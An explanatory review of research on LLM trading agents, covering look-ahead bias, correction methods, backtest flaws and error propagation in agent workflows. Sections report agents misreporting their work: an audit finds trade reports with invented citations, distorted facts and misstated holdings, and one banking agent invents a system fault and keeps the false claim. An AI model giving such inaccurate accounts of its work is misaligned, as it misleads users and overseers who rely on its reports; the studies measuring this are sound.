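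In a second experiment, which seems to show the opposite, four models sorted 30 assets into groups by expected return for the coming month. In the US market, their rankings after their boundaries became significantly worse relative to those of an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. There was no significant change in China. Market conditions that happened to suit the older model are at least as plausible an explanation for the US result as lost memory. Lost memory could explain a fall to the older model's level, but all four models ended up well below it, and for three of them the later period was only three months long.

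Agents could also use their memory when they decide what to look up. Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, gave agents 48 historical comparisons between two companies. In one, the simulated date was February 28, 2018, and the agent had to predict whether AMD's or Amazon's revenue would grow faster that year. It could search only filings that were public before that date. (The answer was Amazon, by 31% to about 22%.)

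Before running the agents, Ye asked the models for the companies' later revenue without giving them any documents. Qwen3.8-27B came within 5% of the true figure in 49% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 84%. Ye predicted that an agent would spend more of its search on the company whose future it remembered better. To test this, he compared runs that used real company names with runs in which the names were replaced.

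Neither agent behaved as predicted. Qwen showed no clear effect. On all four of Ye's measures, DeepSeek spent a smaller share of its search on the company it remembered better when it saw real names. It may not have needed to look up what it already knew, but a follow-up experiment didn't confirm this explanation. Replacing the names was also an imperfect control, because DeepSeek could identify 79% of the companies from the remaining text.

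DeepSeek's answers suggest that it made little use of its memory. In 24 of the 48 comparisons, it had given both companies' later revenue correctly every time Ye asked. If it had used those figures to get all 24 right and guessed the rest, it would have been right about 36 times, but it was right 29 times, with or without the companies' names. Memory would not have guaranteed 24 correct answers, because revenue that is 5% off can put two companies in the wrong order. Ye also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a model that reasons might use more of what it remembers.

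In the follow-up, Ye put a future fact directly into the prompt. Ye ran each comparison twice, once with the first company's actual revenue for the coming year and once with the second company's. The agent's search hardly changed, but its answers did. In 17 of the 48 comparisons, it chose whichever company's revenue it had received, and in four it chose the other company. Only one company can have grown faster, so the agent must have been wrong in one of the two runs in each of these 21 comparisons. A later fact can therefore change a decision without making it more accurate. The formula at the start of this section can't represent this effect, because in it memory always moves a forecast toward the true outcome.

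## What is left of reported trading profits under stricter tests?

In its published backtest, the trading agent FinMem had a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla shares over six months. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the volatility of its returns. Other researchers reran the agent over the same months and got 0.93 with one model and 0.40 with another. In a longer test on dozens of companies, FinMem did worse than buying and holding the shares. But small models trained only on older text can predict the next day's returns from headlines, at least before trading costs, so knowledge of later events doesn't explain all of the reported results.

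### Hiding company names

The simplest way to keep a model from recalling what happened to a company is to mask the company, which means replacing its name and stock symbol with a neutral label such as "Company 1". *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) proposed masking and compared trades based on original headlines with trades based on masked ones. In the period covered by the model's training text, the masked headlines produced higher profits, although masking should have lowered profits by making outcomes harder to recall. Glasserman and Lin concluded that a model's general associations with a company can interfere with how it interprets the news, and that this interference reduced profits more than recall increased them.

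Masking also removes knowledge that an analyst could legitimately have used at the time. A recall of 300,000 vehicles is a minor problem for one of the largest carmakers and a disaster for a small one, but the masked text "Company 1 recalls 300,000 vehicles" doesn't show the company's size. And masking often fails to hide the company, as Ye's experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash showed.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tested masking on eleven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models traded SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. They ranked the models by Sharpe ratio in 2010–2020, when the training text could contain the outcomes, and again in 2025, after every model's stated cutoff. They reasoned that removing memory should make the two rankings more alike. Instead, the average rank correlation between them fell from 0.779 to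 0.547 with masking, where 1 means the same order. A stronger instruction not to use later knowledge lowered it to 0.482.

Masking also raised the Sharpe ratios of seven of the eleven models, although removing an unfair advantage should lower them. But the test used one fund and one run per model, so some of these changes could be due to chance. The masking also hid only names and symbols, not dates, so a model that has learned about the market crash of March 2020 could still use that knowledge without knowing the fund's name.

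### Subtracting what a model remembers

Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and correct the model's output. A standard formula calculates a model's token probabilities from scores called logits. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust these scores with two small models. They train one on text that the large model should forget, such as news from after 2010, and the other on text that it should retain, such as news from before 2010. Then

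corrected score = large model's score + α × (retain model's score − forget model's score)

where α sets the strength of the correction. This is the same as multiplying the large model's probability for each token by (retain probability / forget probability)^α and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the large model gives "up" a probability of 80% and "down" 20%. The forget model gives them 60% and 40%, and the retain model 40% and 60%. With α = 1, "up" gets 0.8 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.53 and "down" gets 0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.30. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 64% and 36%. "Up" is still more likely, but by a smaller margin, because part of the large model's confidence matched what only the forget model had learned.

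Merchant and Levy tested the method on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using two 4-billion-parameter models for the correction. When they asked Gemma to suggest takeover targets, the correction greatly reduced how often it named deals it had memorized and barely lowered its score on a general knowledge test. In another test, they trained the forget model on reports about Southwest's and United's performance in 2014–2016 and the retain model on reports for 2022–2024. The correction changed which airline shares Gemma picked, but it removed older knowledge rather than the newer knowledge a backtest has to remove. Neither test measured trading returns.

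The method takes little computing compared with training a new large model. Running two 4-billion-parameter models beside Gemma adds about 30% to the computing needed for each token, and models that only count three-word sequences add almost nothing. However, the small models must predict the same format as the large one. If Gemma starts a list item with a company's name and one small model predicts a stock symbol, the difference between the small models' scores reflects formatting instead of knowledge.

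Li, Wang and Ma's own method, FinCAD, needs only one model but runs it on two prompts. One contains the financial data for the decision. The other leaves the data out and asks the model to recall what happened, like an oracle that knows the future. The program then subtracts the remembered part:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

For example, "buy" might score 2.0 from the data and 1.5 from memory, while "hold" scores 1.8 and 0.5. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 2 × 2.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 for "buy" and 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1 for "hold", so the decision changes from buying to holding.

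An optimization program chooses the memory prompt by trying different instructions on up to 200 examples from 2005–2015 and keeping the one that helps the model recall most accurately whether shares rose or fell. The value of α depends on the company and the date, and it increases when the model is more confident about a price movement on that date than it usually is for that company. If the model is equally confident about Nvidia on every date, the method treats this as a general tendency in its predictions about Nvidia and leaves it unchanged.

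Li and colleagues applied FinCAD to simulated trading in Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon shares from 2010 to 2020. It lowered the final portfolio value by an average of 45% with Qwen2.5-14B and 19% with Phi-4. In Qwen's Nvidia test, $100,000 grew to $237,000 with FinCAD and to $1.09 million without it. In simulated trading in 2025, after the models' cutoffs, FinCAD changed none of Phi-4's results and only two of Qwen's five.

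This pattern fits the idea that the correction removed memory, but it isn't strong evidence. All five shares rose at least sixfold in the earlier period, so any change that made a model buy less would have reduced its profits. The small effect in 2025 was partly built into the method, because the researchers used the models' confidence after their cutoffs to set the scale of α. Even before the correction, when Qwen could still use whatever it remembered, it earned less on all five shares than an investor who held them throughout.

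The ranking test is better evidence for FinCAD, which raised the correlation from 0.779 to 0.846, while masking and stronger instructions lowered it. But the test covered only eleven models and one later year, and the researchers don't claim the improvement is statistically significant. FinCAD also needs an extra calculation for every token, and at a fixed strength it reduced one small DeepSeek model's accuracy on a math test by 21 percentage points. Li and colleagues say it removes memory only partially and that they haven't tested it on larger models. Both output corrections also need token scores, which services that return only text don't provide.

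### Models trained only on older text

A point-in-time model avoids the problem because its training data contains no later text. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web pages, selected by the date a crawler collected them.

Teaching these models to follow instructions could have let later knowledge back in, because the researchers used a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write the example questions and answers. They therefore limited the examples to words from the source page, plus connecting words such as conjunctions and pronouns. A program discarded every example that broke this rule, leaving about 60,000 per year.

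The models then rated 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. In the fair version, the previous year's model rated each headline, so the 2018 model rated 2019 headlines. In the other version, the 2024 model rated all of them, including those whose outcomes may have been in its training text. The researchers repeated both versions with PIT-4B, a larger point-in-time series by Kelly and colleagues, and with ChronoGPT, an older series.

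| Model | Effect on next-day return, fair version | Effect, 2024 model | Sharpe ratio, fair version | Sharpe ratio, 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, base model | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT-4B, base model | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| ChronoGPT, trained to follow instructions | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

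The effects are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and are not daily profits. An effect of 28.3 means that when a headline's rating was one standard deviation higher, the share's return the next day was 0.283 percentage points higher on average. The Sharpe ratios are for a portfolio that each day buys the shares with good headlines and bets against those with bad ones. With DatedGPT, this portfolio earned an average of 0.73% per day in the fair version and 1.02% with the 2024 model.

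Later knowledge therefore seems to have raised DatedGPT's effect by 17%, its Sharpe ratio by 14% and the portfolio's daily return by 40%. Most of DatedGPT's predictive power remained without that knowledge. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.3-70B's headline ratings still predicted returns after the model's cutoff. Memory can't explain DatedGPT's results in a fair test, because its training data contained no text about the outcome.

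Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. This is the change in the next day's return when the difference between the two ratings increases by one standard deviation and the fair rating stays the same. It shows that when the two models disagree, the 2024 model tends to be right, but it can't be added to the 28.3 points to conclude that memory nearly doubles the effect.

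The 2024 model could also be right more often because it is better at reading headlines. Yan and colleagues consider this unlikely, since each DatedGPT model had the same amount of training and PIT-4B's fair results were stable after 2014. But the DatedGPT models' average score on general language tests rose slightly, from 39.4 for 2013 to 41.8 for 2024, so some of the 14% to 40% may come from ordinary improvement rather than memory.

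The main drawback of this method is that it produces weak models. Neither DatedGPT's 2024 model (23.7%) nor PIT-4B did better than guessing on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four answer choices. Such models can classify a headline, but they couldn't work through several filings and a spreadsheet, so their results are weak evidence of what a leading agent would earn without later knowledge. Training each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on a specialized chip, and a point-in-time version of a leading model would take vastly more. Merchant and Levy add that building one may be impossible for earlier dates, because developers collected much of today's training text only recently.

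### Published agents over twenty years

Later knowledge is one reason a published profit may not last. Another is that many tests have covered very few shares and months. FinMem's published results came from five stocks over six months, and those of another system, TradingAgents, came from three stocks over three months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built FINSABER, a program that tests such agents on more companies over a longer time.

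The first reruns of FinMem covered October 2022 to April 2023. On Tesla, the published return was 62%, but the reruns returned 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Holding the shares lost 20%. Results for other companies were mixed. With GPT-4o, FinMem had a lower Sharpe ratio than holding on Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft, but with GPT-4o-mini it did worse only on Microsoft. The reruns may have differed from the original in the model, trading costs and interest rate, since the earlier papers left out some of these details, so the drop in Sharpe ratio from 2.68 can't be attributed to any single flaw.

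The longer test covered 2004 to 2024. For each period, the researchers chose companies from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start, including some that later left the stock exchange. One method picked five companies at random, and another picked companies whose shares had recently risen. The agents traded each company separately, and the researchers averaged the results. The table also includes ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts prices from earlier prices.

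| Strategy | Random companies: Sharpe ratio | Random companies: annual return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |

FinMem traded far too often, and its commissions as a share of its portfolio were five to nine times FinAgent's. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that market movements don't explain. The rest depends on beta, a measure of how strongly the portfolio moves with the market.

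FinAgent's 14.0% return on recent winners is the best in the table. Its returns were less volatile on average than those from holding the same shares (31% against 37%), and its worst losses were smaller (21% against 33%). Li and colleagues see promise in the 14.0% return but conclude from the low Sharpe ratio that the agent needs better risk control, which these figures don't support. More likely, a few huge gains raised the average return but had less effect on the average of the separate Sharpe ratios. An investor who missed those few shares would have done much worse than 14.0%.

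FINSABER does not remove the effect of what a model memorized in training, and GPT-4o's training text covers most of the test period. Any effect of memorization should have helped the agents, so their poor results are more convincing. For the same reason, a good result would not have shown skill. Both agents ran on models from 2024, so the test can't rule out that newer models trade better.

### Tests on markets after the cutoff

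Testing a model on a period after its knowledge cutoff makes correction unnecessary. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* reports that the research paper *Profit Mirage* found that trading agents with very high historical returns lost at least half their performance once the test period moved past the cutoff. The market also differs in a new test period, so the size of this drop doesn't measure the effect of memory alone.

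In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each to trade shares in 20 large US companies between 3 March and 30 June 2025, after the training cutoffs of the leading models at the time. An equal investment in all 20 companies, held throughout, returned 0.4%. According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat this portfolio, but in the paper's results eight of the 13 earned more, with a best return of 2.5%, and all 13 had a smaller maximum loss.

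The result could come from better stock picking or from holding more cash. The models started with cash, while the comparison portfolio was fully invested from the first day, so a model that bought slowly would have lost less when prices fell. In another test, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), all six models lost less than the SPY fund in 2022, but only because they held less stock.

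The choice of companies also made a large difference. In StockBench, Kimi-K2 returned −4.6% with five stocks, 3.2% with ten, 1.9% with 20 and −0.5% with 30. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two lowest-ranked models, also went from −5.7% with five stocks to 2.5% with ten. Kimi-K2 beat the buy-and-hold portfolio by 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the 1.7-point standard deviation across its three runs.

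Short tests have a more basic weakness, which follows from how uncertainty shrinks over time. If returns are roughly independent from day to day, then

t-statistic ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)

and researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they treat a profit as more than luck. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would on average reach only 0.58 in four months and would need four years to reach 2. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, it would take 16 years. In that time developers would replace the model many times, so the test would end long after anyone stopped using the agent.

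Live tests, in which agents make decisions before the outcomes exist, are the safest against leakage and usually the shortest. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models (Qwen3-Max, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Every four hours, the agents could make simulated trades at live prices in 17 US stocks and six cryptocurrencies. Some versions of the agents had extra tools, a memory of earlier decisions, trading rules or a team of specialized agents. By the formula above, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of 0.29 after a month.

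During the month, models overtook each other in total return between 19 and 29 times, depending on the version. Their rankings for skills such as using tools or following rules changed at most eight times. Grok 4.20 had the highest return in the version with extra tools but the lowest score for using them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that returns are a poor measure of an agent's abilities. The month was too short to determine whether the skills they scored would earn money in the long run.

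Running more agents doesn't solve the problem. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' real money in a market of 12 cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days in February and March 2026. All the agents used the same model and traded during the same 21 days, so their results aren't independent. A rising market could have made most of them profitable.

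### Costs, failed companies and luck

A test without later knowledge can still report a profit that no investor could have earned. Each cause needs its own remedy:

| Cause | How it inflates the profit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Later knowledge | The model or its data contain outcomes from after the simulated date | Point-in-time models and data, or tests after the cutoff |
| Survivorship | The test leaves out companies that failed or left the market | Lists of the companies that existed on each date |
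| Trading costs | The test leaves out commissions and the difference between buying and selling prices | Subtracting realistic costs from every trade |
| Chance | Researchers try many strategies or periods and report the best | Longer tests, with the strategy fixed in advance |

Survivorship bias alone may have a modest effect. Studies cited with the FINSABER results estimate that leaving out failed investments adds 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points to annual returns. Choosing famous winners inflates returns far more. In FINSABER, holding Tesla returned 38% per year, compared with 6.7% for the randomly chosen companies. A researcher who tests an agent on Tesla because it is well known today has used later knowledge to choose the stock, even if the model has no such knowledge.

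A researcher who tries enough strategies can get an impressive result by chance. If 20 worthless strategies each have a 5% chance of passing a significance test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing 20 versions of one worthless strategy, with different prompts, models or starting months, would have a similar effect, although the chance would be lower if the results were closely related.

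Trading costs matter most for strategies that trade every day. Yan and colleagues mention no costs for the DatedGPT portfolio, which earned 0.73% per day in the fair version. If it replaced all its positions daily, it would buy and later sell one group of shares, and sell and later buy back the other. A cost of about 0.18% on each of these four trades would use up the whole profit. Trading usually costs less than that for large companies' shares but can cost more for small companies' shares.

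At 0.73% per day, money would grow more than sixfold in a year. No real fund could expect to earn that for a decade, so the figure probably includes price changes that an investor could not have captured. For example, a headline may appear after the market closes, and the price may already have moved by the first trade the next morning. *Beyond Agent Architecture* uses a small example on US shares to show that assumptions about costs and order timing can change how researchers interpret a strategy's results.

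*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that some news seemed to predict returns until the researchers replayed it according to its publication time. The agents earned just as much without headlines, and by the time they reacted to the right kind of news, most of the price movement was over. This is consistent with the finding that point-in-time models can tell good news from bad, but it suggests that much of the return linked to that skill arrives before an agent can trade.

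Many studies don't provide the details needed to judge these problems. Xia and colleagues checked the 80 studies in their survey that tested an agent's trades. Of these, 47 gave usable information about trading costs, 48 explained how they chose companies or handled those that disappeared, and 50 kept the data used to develop a strategy separate from later test data.

Newer studies seem to report trading costs more often. Only 1 of the 19 studies from the first search, which ended in March 2026, reported them, compared with 46 of the 61 from a later search. But the first search covered several databases and the second only one, and the first group's details were checked more thoroughly. These differences could explain some of the increase. The reported costs may also be unrealistic.

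### Reported profit as evidence for real trading

*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that reported alpha from trading agents should not count as evidence that they are ready for use. The newsletter harbourfrontquant, in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, summarizes the paper's proposals, which include six minimum reporting rules and a design that divides the work instead of having one language model do everything from reading the news to placing the order. The language model would only extract information from news, filings and transcripts. Independent statistical models would make forecasts, and separate programs would control risk, decide the size of each trade and place orders.

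Using a language model to read documents and a separate model to forecast makes errors easier to find. A researcher can compare an extracted revenue figure with the filing and train the forecasting model only on data from before the test. But later knowledge can still affect the results. If the language model rates a headline instead of copying a number from it, the rating can depend on an outcome the model remembers, and the error will pass into the forecasting model.

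*Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, calls for researchers to state which model they used, its knowledge cutoff, and how they built and selected the strategy. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* recommends publishing each agent's alpha with its t-statistic and the average share of its money in stocks, and comparing the agent over the same days with SPY, an equal investment in all the available shares, and a simple trend-following rule. In its own tests, the trend rule made more than every agent in 2020 and 2026. No agent had a significant alpha in any run, and the agents' trades did no better than trades in randomly chosen shares from the same industry.

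A flawed backtest can still help rule out an agent. If an agent loses to a simple strategy even though the model's training data may have included the outcomes, there is little reason to expect a profit in a live market, where the outcomes haven't happened yet. A high return in the same test is much weaker evidence, because memorized outcomes, omitted trading costs, the choice of stocks or luck could have produced it.

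These tests also give some support to the proposal to have separate programs control risk and trade size. When the researchers added risk rules to the prompt, the six models changed how much they invested but not what they bought, and they followed the rules much better than they picked stocks. A firm could therefore test how well an agent follows risk limits separately from how well it picks stocks.

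## How does a false claim turn into a trade?

One wrong figure can produce a wrong order even if every later step uses it correctly. Agents can also trade without taking an important fact into account. In a 2026 audit of 13 trading agents, such trades were more common than trades that relied on an invented or distorted fact.

### A stale price on its way to an order

The invented company from the beginning earned $3 per share in 2025. Its shares cost $30 at the end of 2024 and cost $45 now. Suppose an agent manages $1 million and values the company at 15 times earnings, or $45 per share. For every 10% by which this value exceeds the share price, it invests 1% of the money. At the current price it should buy nothing, but suppose it retrieves the 2024 price instead:

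| Step | What the agent does | What could stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Takes $30 from a table of year-end prices | Comparing the date of the price with today's date |
| Summary | Writes "trades at 10 times earnings" and leaves out the date | Keeping the date and source next to the number |
| Recommendation | Compares the value of $45 with $30 and recommends buying for a 50% gain | Fetching the price again |
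| Position size | Sets aside 5% of the money, or $50,000 | A cap on each position, which limits the damage but doesn't reveal the error |
| Order | Divides $50,000 by $30 and orders 1,666 shares | Comparing the broker's quote of $45 with the price in the recommendation |

At the current price the order costs $74,970, about 50% more than the agent allocated. A larger price error also leads to a larger position. If the agent had retrieved a price of $40 from last month, it would have calculated an expected gain of 12.5% and allocated only $12,500.

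The error becomes much harder to see once the summary leaves out the date of the price. After that, even a person who has to approve the trade may not notice it. The broker's quote is the last chance to catch it. If the agent had set $30 as the most it would pay, the order would not go through.

A well-written recommendation does not protect against a bad trade. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) warns that in financial software generally, a wrong tool, parameter or permission can matter more than the fluency of the final answer.

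Xia and colleagues describe a similar path for a fabricated earnings report. The agent buys before anyone can verify the report and loses money when the correction arrives. If other agents treat its purchase as a signal, their automatic sell orders could deepen the fall. The agent would lose money immediately only if other investors had also believed the report, because otherwise the error would not have affected the price. Only one of the studies in the survey focuses on hallucination, so this sequence is based mostly on reasoning rather than measurement.

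### Ten steps that are each 98% right

Suppose an agent takes ten steps from a question to an order and gets each one right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of its orders would involve at least one error.

Errors at different steps of a real task are related, because the steps share a model, a set of sources and often a single figure. A confusing fiscal-year label can mislead an agent about revenue, earnings and guidance in the same task. One error can also make the next more likely. For example, the GPT-4o banking agent that invented a system fault maintained that false claim after researchers gave it the correct data.

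If each step is still right 98% of the time overall, this dependence can't push the share of orders without an error from 82% to below 80%. Ten steps produce an average of 0.2 errors per order, so if no two errors ever fall in the same order, they affect 20% of orders. If all ten steps always fail together, errors affect only 2% of orders, and the share without an error rises to 98%.

The calculation is less useful for estimating bad trades, because some errors don't change the decision and a later step may correct others. How a tester scores each step also matters. In the stale-price example, the agent correctly applies its rules to the input at four of the five steps, but all five outputs are wrong. A tester who checks the steps separately, with correct inputs, would find only the retrieval error and might miss how much harm it does later.

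*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) tested 22 models and found that scores were 15.4 lower, apparently in percentage points, on complete workflows than on single tasks. The workflows also require the model to interpret the request and verify the tools, and this added difficulty may explain part of the drop.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Standard Benchmarks Fail* that scores for accuracy and returns hide problems such as hallucinated facts and stale data. They want researchers to examine the workflow as well as the model. The paper's first version, from February 2025, proposed ten risk measures and listed "temporal misalignment" among the dangers. *From Tasks to Teams* applies the same idea to groups of agents, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Its ten probes cover the model, the workflow, the interaction between agents and the whole system.

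A standard quality score can miss an error even in the final recommendation. *Sell Me This Stock* replayed 23-turn advisory conversations with eight models, once with correct market data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, the agents gave recommendations that didn't fit the user's risk profile in 65% to 99% of turns. The quality score barely changed, because it measures general relevance and doesn't account for a share's risk. The manipulation was deliberate, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary data errors lead to unsuitable recommendations.

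### What a summary leaves out

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the summary step in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They collected 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from fiscal 2025 and companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies. A model condensed each document into 20 bullet points. Another model read either the full document or the bullet points, and estimated how likely the company's shares were to lose more than 5% over the next quarter ("bear"), gain more than 5% ("bull"), or do neither ("neutral"). The researchers instructed this model to ignore the share price and valuation, so the labels are not quite sell, buy and hold recommendations.

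The researchers counted how often the most likely label differed from the one based on the full document:

| What the second model read | Changed judgments, quarterly reports | Changed judgments, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary with instructions to keep the context | 21.2% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini wrote these summaries, and the percentages are averages for two judging models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The published average and spread imply that one judge changed its judgment about 11% of the time when it reread the quarterly reports, and the other about 3%. Some descriptions of the experiment put this rate at 9% to 11%, which fits only the less consistent judge.

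To find out what the summaries had left out, Lee and colleagues split the quarterly reports into individual facts. They labeled each fact as a headline result, as context (such as a caveat or a comparison with last year) or as boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% in the summaries. The researchers then took the summaries that had changed a judgment and added back some of the missing facts. Adding context restored the original judgment in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. The difference was smaller for earnings calls (33%, compared with 19% to 27%).

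Lost content is therefore an important cause, but it may not be the only one. More than 60% of the changed judgments stayed changed after the context returned, and the study doesn't report how many statements in the summaries were false. The better results with the revised instructions are also hard to interpret, because those instructions asked for caveats and comparisons but also told the model to preserve the direction of the investment judgment.

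False and missing content can be hard to separate. On an earnings call, managers of the defense company Lockheed Martin described Golden Dome as an opportunity they could not yet quantify and warned that they could not rule out further problems in older programs. GPT-5.4-mini's summary exaggerated the opportunity by calling munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. Gemini's judgment was neutral for the full transcript but bull for the summary.

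Judgments also differed in about a quarter of cases when two different models summarized the same document. Longer summaries helped only partly. Even with 40 bullet points, judgments changed much more often than they did on rereading.

The main experiment didn't compare the labels with actual returns, so it doesn't show whether the changed judgments were worse. Lee and colleagues did compare predictions with actual returns, in a commercial forecasting product. Their results imply that ordinary summaries reduced the correlation between the two by about 12% compared with the full documents. But summaries that an agent had selected by checking them against the source raised it by 8.3%, so the full document doesn't always lead to the best forecast. The researchers give no margin of error for either figure.

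### Forecasts from scrambled indicators

An agent with complete market data may still have no basis for a forecast. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether the price of a share or cryptocurrency would rise over days or weeks. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody could reliably know the answer. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment. He chose dates after the models' training cutoffs and balanced the cases so that the price rose in half of them.

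In the main comparison, Aggarwal gave the models different versions of a panel with prices and technical indicators, which are statistics that traders calculate from past prices and trading volume. In the scrambled version, he replaced the values of six indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date. In another version, he replaced everything except the asset's name.

| Panel | Share of responses with a forecast |
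|---|---|
| Prices and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel with real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel with indicators from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel with all figures from another date | 36.8% |

The models were more willing to forecast when they had more data, and whether the data came from the right date made almost no difference. Aggarwal kept the figures in the false panels consistent with each other, so the models had no way to detect that they came from the wrong period. The result therefore doesn't show that models ignore visible mistakes. In a separate set of 40 cases, where the panel belonged to a different asset, only 3.5% of responses contained a forecast.

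Individual models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 made a forecast in 4.2% of cases with the smallest panel, 62.5% with the full real panel and 70.8% with the scrambled one. Claude Haiku 4.5's and Claude Opus 4.8's forecast rates also changed a lot depending on the panel. Three other models almost always made a forecast and four never did, although most of the responses from one of those four were unreadable.

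Many of these commitments were weak. In the 40-case set, Aggarwal counted 6.5% of responses as forecasts without data and 54.0% with a full panel, but only 7.5% of the full-panel responses gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. A model that answers "55%" to an unpredictable question has hardly made a false claim. A program that buys whenever the probability exceeds 50% would still trade on that answer, while one that requires 65% would not.

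The forecasts were still worse than chance: excluding answers of exactly 50%, the models got the direction right 35.6% of the time. They mostly followed recent price trends and agreed with each other in 90% of cases, so the result could reflect one unlucky bet that many models shared. It isn't strong evidence that models are always worse than a coin toss.

The models could often recognize an unanswerable question when asked. Telling them to decide first whether anyone could know the answer cut the share of forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.

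Aggarwal also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 540 artificial examples, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. On the 40 original cases, the trained model made no forecasts, with or without a panel. It still answered every question it could resolve from the data, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. With only 40 cases, its true rate of forecasting could still be as high as about 9%.

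The training was less reliable when the response format left no room for reasoning. In the seven versions trained on the full set of examples, the model still made few forecasts, but it often chose a web search that could not reveal the future. Its accuracy on answerable questions also fell sharply. One version trained on 516 examples made a forecast for all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrencies and weather. This matters for trading software that asks only for a decision and a number. An agent that can reason before it fills in an order may avoid the problem, but Aggarwal didn't test real order forms.

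### Claims, evidence and actions in simulated accounts

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents wrote with the information they had and the actions they took. Thirteen models each managed a simulated account of 1 million yuan and could trade ten stocks on Shanghai's STAR Market. Each model made three decisions per trading day from 2 March to 30 June 2026, for a total of 3,198 decisions. The researchers audited 1,070 decision points at which an agent traded. In 781 of them (73%), they found at least one mismatch between what the agent wrote and its information or actions.

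Four of the eight checks compare the agent's report, its order and the simulator's response with the change in the agent's account. The table combines these four checks, and its percentages are calculated from the published rates for each model.

| What the researchers checked | What counts as a gap | Share of trading points |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The agent submits no valid report, or a record doesn't match the shares it bought or sold | 9% |
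| Cited facts | The agent invents a citation, distorts a fact, or cites material that contradicts its reasoning or trade | 34% |
| Key facts | The agent omits or only partly addresses a fact that matters to the decision | 50% |
| Account | The agent misstates its holdings, costs, profits or available cash | 15% |
| Continuity | The agent doesn't fully explain how a trade follows from its previous trade in the same share | 9% |

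In one example of a distorted fact, an agent described a company's forecast profit as already earned. An agent would have a gap in key facts if it bought a share because revenue had grown but ignored a large loss in the same document. To identify such gaps fairly, the annotators listed the important facts before they saw the agent's report or trade, and they could not use later prices. An agent could pass if it mentioned an unfavorable fact and explained why it had traded anyway.

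The 73% covers more than false claims. A trading point counts if it fails any one check, and gaps include cases that the researchers could not verify, which alone account for 2.8% of trading points. Half of the trading points have a gap in key facts, a category that depends on what the annotators considered important. Two of the researchers labeled the trades independently and agreed about 96% of the time, and two outside finance professionals helped settle the rest. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, although other analysts might have listed different key facts.

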